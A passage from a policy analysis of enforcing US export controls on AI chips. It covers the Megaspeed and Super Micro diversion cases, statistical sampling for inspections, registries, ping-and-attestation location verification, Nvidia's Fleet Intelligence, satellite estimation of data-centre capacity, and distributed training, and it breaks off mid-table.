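Megaspeed seems to have obstructed at least one inspection, the visit with the unopened boxes that Jensen Huang described to the Senate, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). If that visit led to the June 2025 ban, Nvidia cut off a customer for obstructing an inspection and then said five months later that its checks had found nothing out of place. Nvidia also said that November that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. At least in the published accounts,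 it did not mention that it had already cut the company off.

It is also unclear when the chips stopped arriving. Nvidia says the June 2025 ban never lapsed, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that large shipments to Speedmatrix continued for eight months after the ban, either from Nvidia or through third parties. If third parties made the shipments, Nvidia's ban covered its own sales but not those of the companies that build its chips into servers.

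None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. When Commerce put the company and six others on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Bloomberg linked the data centres behind the Shanghai loans to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violation.

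The lack of proof doesn't clear Megaspeed, because the American investigation stalled. After Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS, staff on the case had to go through the BIS head before contacting Nvidia, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. The criminal investigation is still open.

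### Dummy servers

The inspectors at Megaspeed had an incomplete list, while prosecutors say those in the Super Micro case saw fake servers. In March 2026 the US attorney in Manhattan charged three men connected with the server maker, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. No court has convicted them. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* rightly warns against treating the $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, though the indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China.

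To get past inspections, the group allegedly filled the site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there.

Server makers already had reason to distrust serial-number stickers. In 2024, after the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into smuggling, Super Micro and Dell spot-checked customers in Southeast Asia. Some customers had copied serial numbers onto other machines, and some had changed the number stored in the server's operating system, according to Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, which summarises reporting by The Information.

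Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials before the visit. On arrival, inspectors should check the people they meet against that list, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a server and request an attestation from its chips, because a secret key inside a chip is far harder to copy than a label. Even without that test, an inspector who knew the size of the orders might have become suspicious on seeing the building, since according to the indictment the buyer could not have stored or used that many servers.

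### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. Suppose a list gives the serial number of every chip that should be at a site, and the inspector picks *n* of them at random. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

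| Share of chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (50,000 of 136,000) | 7 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If all of Megaspeed's uncounted chips had been missing, seven random checks would probably have revealed a shortfall. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 299 would probably catch a 1 percent shortfall among 10,000 chips or a million. But for a company with 136,000 chips, 1 percent is 1,360 chips, well above the roughly 750 H100s that trigger a licence requirement under the November 2026 remote-access rule.

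The formula assumes that the list is complete. If Nvidia's inspectors had drawn their sample from the 86,000 chips they had catalogued, they could have checked all 86,000 without learning anything about the other 50,000. Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in Iraq in the 1980s, when they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

It also assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing chip. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, a 10 percent shortfall looks like 5 percent, and the sample has to grow from 29 to 59. If replicas always fool the inspector, no sample is large enough. The inspector must also count a box that the operator refuses to open as a missing chip. Otherwise the operator can hide missing chips by refusing to open the boxes that should contain them. Since smugglers usually move whole servers, the inspector learns little more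 from checking all eight chips in a server than from checking one.

Broken chips cause false alarms. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that the operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If nobody updates the list for a year, a sample of 299 has about a three-in-four chance of including a chip the operator has replaced for ordinary reasons. An inspector looking for small shortfalls therefore needs a record of repairs as well as sales.

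### Registries, returns and rewards

A central registry of serial numbers and owners is the obvious remedy for an incomplete list. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run one, and think it could be working within about a year. Chipmakers and server makers could register new chips. Older chips would be harder to register because their owners would have to do it, and owners who have already sold some illegally have the most reason not to.

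A registry would also go out of date at the first resale unless sellers had to report the new owner. American companies could do this fairly easily, but it would be harder to get reports from small resellers abroad. Avellar and Grunewald concede that covering re-exports may require more cooperation than some governments will give. Nvidia may have more influence here than BIS. In November 2026 it told partners including Dell and Super Micro to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and the partners told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*. A company that can stop its partners' deliveries can presumably also make them report every serial number and buyer. Those reports would have exposed the gap in the Megaspeed count much sooner.

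With a registry, BIS could check chips without visiting the data centre. In a random return request, it would name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, which is meant to be too little time to fetch it from China. BIS could lend a replacement while it examined the original. The sampling table applies here too, so about 30 requests would be enough to detect a 10 percent shortfall.

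Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would put little burden on owners, because data centres already replace failed chips. But their evidence comes from A100s and H100s. Nvidia's newer rack systems hold 72 chips in 18 trays of four, so an owner would have to take four chips out of service to return one. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Remote location checks work only on chips that are switched on, so site inspections remain the best way to find out what is in a box, but they are expensive and intrusive. Live video inspections cost less, and an inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. In both cases, it matters who inspects. Nvidia had a commercial interest in Megaspeed when it counted the company's chips. BIS doesn't have that conflict but has little money for inspections, so Avellar and Grunewald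 suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, though no such system exists yet.

An inspection can show that chips are missing, but seldom where they went. An insider may know, which is the argument for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act's rewards for informants. One good informant could expose years of smuggling, because a dealer's records also cover earlier sales. The rewards would also make estimates of smuggling harder to interpret for a while. If the rewards worked, known cases would rise even if smuggling stayed the same, and officials could easily mistake better detection for more smuggling.

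## Checking where a chip is

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its reply to a server. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas an inspector may need days to reach a data centre in Malaysia. The method can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but it can't distinguish between neighbouring data centres. It works only if the owner keeps the chip switched on, connected and running software that replies.

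### Why satellite positioning doesn't suit data centres

Satellite positioning seems the obvious choice, since it finds a phone to within a few metres. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared it with two alternatives in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*:

| Method | How it works | Usual precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The device works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Easy to fake; poor reception indoors |
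| Local networks | The device reports nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers | 50–500 m | Insecure infrastructure; usually needs an extra antenna |
| Ping timing | Servers at known places time the device's answers | 10–1,000 km | Coarse; needs a network of secure servers |

Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. An owner could put an antenna on the roof, but the regulator would then rely on equipment that a suspected smuggler controls. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal costs about $200.

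Internet addresses are easier to collect but no more reliable. An address is a label that a network gives a connection and, unlike a ping, doesn't measure anything physical. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 Nvidia B300s through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The chips' addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava warned that a proxy or private network could route traffic through China while the chips sat elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

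### From challenge to circle

A ping alone would show only that some computer had answered. The check therefore combines timing with attestation, the signed statement that identifies a chip and its software:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key inside the chip and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the secret key can produce one.
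2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, opens an encrypted connection to the chip. The chip sends a signed statement of its identity and a digital summary of its firmware, which the landmark compares with the chipmaker's records.
3. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
4. The chip sends back an answer that depends on both the number and its key, and the landmark stops the clock.
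5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered. The chip must be inside a circle of that radius.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Another computer near the landmark can't answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key. That computer could forward the challenge to the real chip, but forwarding takes time, so the chip's true distance still affects the result.

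*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same sequence, with the encrypted connection before the challenge. This order is useful because doing the slow cryptographic work first shortens the timed step, and each millisecond in that step adds at least 100 km to the radius.

The regulator can check attestations without using the chipmaker's own service. Intel, for example, offers a service that can check attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200. But an outside service still relies on Nvidia having put the keys in the right chips and kept proper records of them.

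### A four-millisecond answer from Singapore

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so it spent at most 2 milliseconds on each leg. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, which puts the chip within about 400 km:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed = ½ × 4 × 200 = 400 km

The chip could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China if the signal travelled at fibre speed, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

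Some links are faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A regulator who wants a limit that no smuggler can beat should use the vacuum speed, which widens the circle to 600 km. The wider circle doesn't change the result here, since Hainan is still far outside it.

Network delay matters more. Cables seldom follow a straight line, routers take time to pass messages on, and a busy connection makes messages wait. If the chip stays where it is and the network adds delay, the circle grows:

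| Round trip to Singapore | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at vacuum speed | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fibre speed |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

Even if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, an answer within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan. A 20-millisecond answer doesn't show that the chip is in China, because it could come from a chip in Singapore with a bad connection. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, which removes delays from brief congestion but not from a route that is always indirect.

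Whoever controls the server around a chip can delay the chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so only a quick answer is strong evidence of the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence".

Adding landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur also gets an answer within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from there and can't be in Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to combine such measurements. One works out how far the chip could be from its claimed position in each direction, and is the better way to decide whether the chip could be in a forbidden country. The other searches for the most likely position, which could give investigators a place to start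 looking.

Vietnam would be a harder case than Singapore. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. That is possible with a good local connection, but half a millisecond of software delay would use up most of the margin.

Published estimates of precision differ because they assume different networks. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that such a system could hardly do better than about 20 km even in the best conditions. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design note that draws on interviews with seven professors, gives a median error of less than 100 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud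 GPU Attestation* reports 79 km for a B200 in a region with many landmarks and 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest landmark was farther away. For most export rules, any of these would be precise enough to identify the country, except near a border.

### The H100 prototype and the cost

The H100 demonstration showed that an existing chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary".

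IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million covers setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies. But $1 million spread over 500 servers for three years is about $56 per server per month, with nothing left for staff. The IAPS estimate is more plausible for a smaller network around the countries where smuggling is most likely. It also covers only collecting the measurements, so BIS would have to pay separately for people to investigate them.

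Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET studied ways to verify a chip's location. They found that pings and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that pings were more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably use pings for most chips and add a small number of inspections.

This combination is attractive because pings greatly reduce the number of chips an inspector has to check, even though they don't locate the missing ones. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, 97,000 of them respond from the right country, and smugglers have taken 300 of the 3,000 that don't respond. By the sampling formula for inspections, an inspector who samples from the whole inventory needs nearly 1,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of discovering that a chip is missing, while one who samples only from the 3,000 unresponsive chips needs 29.

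*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but two to four years away, compared with IAPS's estimate of six months. The two deal with different opponents. IAPS recommends starting with the narrow problem of showing that chips are outside restricted countries, rather than the general problem of finding any chip anywhere. An international agreement has to work even when a government is cheating, and governments have far more money and skill than most smugglers.

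### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool that customers installed themselves. In May 2026, the company made it generally available at no charge for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Converge Digest (2026). Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell includes the B200 and B300.

The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. Nvidia's software page says the agent collects each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory data and errors. It also monitors the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. The agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud but doesn't change the server's settings, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*.

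Customers can view their chips by "compute zone", which Nvidia describes as including groups of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. This view helps operators manage their own equipment, but a regulator needs to know whether the operator supplied the location or Nvidia measured it.

Nvidia has a way to measure which country a chip is in, and told Wccftech that it had demonstrated the technology privately. Avellar and Grunewald say the technology estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs. It is less clear how many customers have it. Wccftech reported in December 2025 that an initial rollout was beginning. But Tom's Hardware wrote in October 2026 that Nvidia had yet to release its locating tool, so the general release in May might not have included it.

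Attestation covers fewer chips than monitoring does. Fleet Intelligence can verify a chip's integrity cryptographically only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's announcement. Hopper chips can also support attestation, since Intel's service already checks attestations from H100s. But for now, an operator could report an H100 or H200 through Fleet Intelligence without the cryptographic proof that makes a location check hard to fake. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere chips.

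Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 chips is for Fleet Intelligence as a whole, so the number using the location function could be lower.

Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what the program collects, but not how accurately Nvidia's servers estimate a chip's position or how they treat a suspicious delay. No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of either. BIS would need an independent test before relying on Nvidia's results in an audit, preferably one that includes some chips in places unknown to Nvidia and some operators trying to mislead it.

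### Chips that don't answer

A smuggler has little reason to let a diverted chip respond to location checks. El Español describes a chip approved for Singapore that sets off an alert when its response times begin to match a location in China. That could happen if the smuggler were careless or didn't know about the software. A more careful smuggler would turn the software off or block its connection, and the regulator would see that the chip had stopped responding.

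On privacy, IAPS points out that the system lets owners support a claim about where their chips are, but doesn't let a regulator find chips against their owners' will. If few owners take part, a regulator can't infer anything from a chip whose location isn't reported, but if nearly all honest owners are required to take part, such a chip is worth investigating. This is the best reason to agree with Dorsey (2026), who argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an opt-in system isn't enough.

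Even then, most silent chips would probably have an innocent explanation, such as repair, storage or a new firewall. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, owners would replace about 4,500 of every million chips each year, or 12 a day. Network faults and maintenance would silence more. A rule would therefore have to set a limit on how long a chip may stay silent, and require owners to report repairs before an inspector asks.

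New chips also need a deadline for their first location check, because chips still in boxes, like Megaspeed's, can't respond to one. Avellar and Grunewald note that regulators have little visibility into shipping and warehousing. Without a deadline, a smuggler could claim indefinitely that the chips were awaiting installation.

Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. Landmarks can't reach these machines, so the Center for AI Safety proposes on-site audits instead. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which nearby systems regularly check that they are still together. That would make it harder to take a few machines away unnoticed, but it wouldn't show where the group was, so someone could still move all of them at once.

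### Keys, firmware and delay

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone with a copy of the key could run the chip in China while another computer answered from Singapore, and the landmark would record a valid signature and a short delay. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take specialised tools, which would stop most smugglers but not necessarily a government.

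The damage depends on which key leaks. If every chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one can impersonate only that chip and has to repeat the work for the next. A thief who steals the master key, which the chipmaker uses to vouch for all the chips' keys, could make false identities in bulk.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences make each processor behave slightly differently, and a series of measurements can turn that behaviour into a fingerprint. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

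That result is promising, but a national system would need extremely low error rates. A method with 99.9 percent accuracy would misidentify about 1,000 chips in every million. Someone must also record each chip's fingerprint before the chip leaves trusted hands, and tests would have to show that the fingerprint stays recognisable as the chip ages and heats up.

Another weakness is that an owner might reinstall firmware from before the location feature existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough, so a strong system might require new chips. IAPS's cheap software update would still help against ordinary smugglers.

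Adding delay is much easier for a smuggler than stealing a key, but less useful. The delay makes the circle larger, perhaps large enough to cover the whole world, and AI Frontiers points out that such a result could be a warning sign. IAPS warns that if a system assumes ordinary internet speeds, the owner of a private fibre line could make a distant chip appear closer than it is, because the line avoids much of the usual congestion. Using the speed of light in a vacuum removes this risk, but it makes the circles larger and requires more landmarks.

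### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the method would work at scale, and argue that it would create security risks and cost honest companies money. Supporters have an answer to each, though some answers apply only to the simplest version of the system:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that tracking works on a large scale | The H100 prototype works, and existing chips have the necessary hardware |
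| Tracking software gives attackers a new way in | A ping needs no access to the customer's data and no hidden way into the chip |
| Governments could use it for surveillance | Companies hold the data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering |
| Honest companies pay while smugglers evade the checks | The checks are cheap and let officials concentrate on chips without a good answer |

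The argument that location checks are feasible is convincing for a pilot project but not yet for a worldwide mandate. A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence by starting with one chip model in a few countries and publishing how many chips responded, how many stopped responding, and what inspectors then found.

Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' communications. The Center for AI Safety says a location check gives no such access. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

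Burga is right about a bare ping, but Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Its agent sends an American company utilisation and power readings, which can show when a customer is busy and roughly how hard its chips are working. A foreign cloud provider could reasonably accept the ping but object to sending the other data. A rule could avoid this dispute by requiring only the chip's identity, its firmware version and the timed answer.

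Monitoring software can also have flaws. Lava found a serious one in DCGM Exporter, the Nvidia tool that had exposed the B300s. It let an attacker crash the monitoring without a password, and Nvidia has since fixed the flaw. The Fleet Intelligence agent is a different program but builds on the same Nvidia toolkit. The risk of such flaws is a good reason to keep a mandatory program small and let outsiders test it, though it doesn't make location checks unacceptable, since data centres already run monitoring software.

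Tech Policy Press makes the argument about burden most forcefully, predicting "regulatory theater" in which legitimate companies pay for unproven systems and handle false alarms while smugglers keep operating through shell companies. False alarms would be common, but a shell company doesn't help a smuggled chip respond to a landmark from the right country. Unless the smuggler can also fake the signature, the chip stops responding, and an official can begin investigating with its serial number and last known buyer.

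Location checks help only if someone investigates the chips that fail to respond. If BIS received thousands of reports of such chips but no more money to investigate them, it could be no better off. To answer the surveillance objection, the Center for AI Safety proposes that companies do the first review. This would spare BIS much of the work, but it would also let Nvidia decide which of its customers' unresponsive chips were suspicious.

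Location checks may benefit some buyers. IAPS argues that the checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. A data-centre company in Malaysia might accept them in return for faster licences, and a regulator could offer that exchange before making the checks compulsory. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) proposes much the same technical design as IAPS, with signed challenges from servers at known locations. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the legal requirement it supports.

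### What a correct location doesn't reveal

A chip can be where its licence says and still serve a forbidden customer. El Español points out that a location check can't distinguish an authorised company from another client using chips in the same facility. If a Chinese company rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia, the check will correctly place them all in Malaysia but won't detect the rental, which is large enough to need a licence under the November 2026 remote-access rule.

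The location check doesn't show who owns the chip or what it is computing. A chip that trains a model and one that answers users' questions can have the same response time.

Location data also can't show whether nearby chips form a single cluster. IAPS suggests that regulators could use it to notice large concentrations of chips, such as those covered by Biden's reporting order. But the data is precise to 20 km at best, so 10,000 chips in one building look the same as 10,000 spread over ten data centres around a city.

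## Finding and measuring clusters

A location check can't show which chips form a cluster, so someone has to find the buildings, estimate how much computing equipment they hold and work out how they are connected. Analysts can measure the world's largest AI data centres fairly well from outside, but American law now applies to clusters about a thousand times smaller, which look much like a hotel's cooling plant from the air.

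### What shows from outside

AI data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so most need cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find large sites for its public database. They look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have.

The search usually starts with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images can show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

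Permits contain much of the information missing from the images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity is often close to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many governments don't publish the permits.

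Grid connections are becoming weaker evidence at the largest sites. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the biggest campuses proposed in 2025 are planned with their own off-grid power plants, so a utility's records wouldn't show their consumption. Gas turbines are easy to photograph, though, and in the United States they also need an air permit.

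The method does not work on some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent, well above the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. Most of the remaining capacity is probably missing because the database concentrates on American sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more, not because it is hidden.

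### From fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI first estimates a site's IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, and then converts that into chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and other IT equipment

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate the capacity of each cooling unit. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

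Other estimates are less precise. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, but Epoch AI tuned the model on some of those values, so the test was not fully independent. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

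Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second at 946 megawatts. The gap is well within the margin of error, so the order could be wrong. These figures are capacities, and a site may draw less power.

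Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) explains the 946-megawatt figure. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists three groups of chips whose servers need about 830 megawatts, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. As a check, the analysts estimated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. Both estimates are within about 10 percent of the figure based on the company's filing. If the company had published nothing, analysts would have had only these rougher estimates.

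Power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the analyst also knows the type of chip. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 1,180 per megawatt. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has only about 480 per megawatt. It has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Horinger used Nvidia's latest chips would have arrived at about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity. Estimates can also change when the chip type is known. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a cut in the Horinger estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November 2026.

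An agency that wanted to repeat this work would need its own image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its calculations but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

### One megawatt against 946

The November 2026 remote-access rule applies to clusters larger than about 760 H100s. That many chips fill 95 eight-chip servers, which draw 10.2 kilowatts each:

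- 95 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 970 kilowatts for the servers
- 970 × 1.14 ≈ 1.1 megawatts of IT power
- 946 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 860 such clusters in the power capacity of Colossus 2

With newer chips, the cluster would be even smaller. SpaceX's filing gives about 2 kilowatts per chip for Nvidia's GB300 servers. At that rate, the 222 B300s that fit under the limit would need less than half a megawatt.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a cluster looks like at four sizes. The last column draws on their analysis and on the records available for tracing chips.

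| H100-equivalents | Power | From the air | In electricity records | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | A major customer | Images, permits, company filings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | Looks like a factory or cryptocurrency mine | Images, with power records as a check |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Looks like a cold store or supermarket | Sales records, inventories, informants |
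| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of similar customers | Sales records, inventories, informants |

Clusters become easier to detect in satellite images at around 10 megawatts, because cooling towers rarely make economic sense below 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt figure relies on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

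Other tools have narrower uses. Drones give sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only if someone already suspects the site and can place a sensor nearby.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

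Even a perfect photograph would often be useless for enforcing the American limit. A Chinese company could rent 800 H100s in a data centre that holds 50,000, and the building would look the same with or without that customer.

### Counting from inside

An inspector inside the building can check the operator's inventory against the machines, using the sampling method for finding missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This needs no new technology, so governments could start as soon as they agree to let the inspectors in.

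Comparing the inventory with power meter readings, as Malaysia's disclosure plan would allow, can reveal undeclared chips that are running but not ones that are switched off.

Neither the inventory nor the meter shows which chips work together. To find out, an inspector has to look at the cables and switches between servers or measure the traffic on them. Satellites and outside internet monitoring can't replace this, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. The building's outside connection carries mostly occasional downloads, software updates and copies of the model.

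### When several sites count as one

The remote-access rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as sites that share computing resources or workloads. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the limit by splitting an order. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that companies can't necessarily assess each facility on its own.

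The distance between buildings does not show whether their computers are linked. Neighbouring halls may never exchange data, and a single model may be training across sites on different continents. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. That is sensible for a database of buildings, but it does not identify which computers are linked.

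The rule depends on whether sites share work, and a customer can change that in software from one day to the next. A cable connecting the sites doesn't show that they share work, since almost every data centre is connected to the internet.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from one provider in Malaysia and 400 from another in Thailand. Each site offers about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit of 12 million, but together they exceed it. If the company uses both for one training run, the sites appear to be linked. Each provider can see its own chips and some encrypted traffic to an address abroad, and may not know that the other provider exists. The licence requirement depends on what a party knows, so BIS would have trouble enforcing it against either provider. BIS could make the rule easier to apply by defining a link as a measurable amount of traffic between sites over a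 set period, though recent training methods need little such traffic.

### Training across distant sites

*Agora (2026)*, a proposal for training over the internet with anyone's hardware, notes that a single slow device can stall an ordinary training run because the chips combine their results after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of results for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

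DiLoCo, a training method from researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes, which cuts communication about 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Developers can also reduce communication by rounding the numbers they send or leaving out the least important ones. Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute for the same result.

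*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* separates large companies that connect their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Both have made progress:

| Project | Model size | Sites | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
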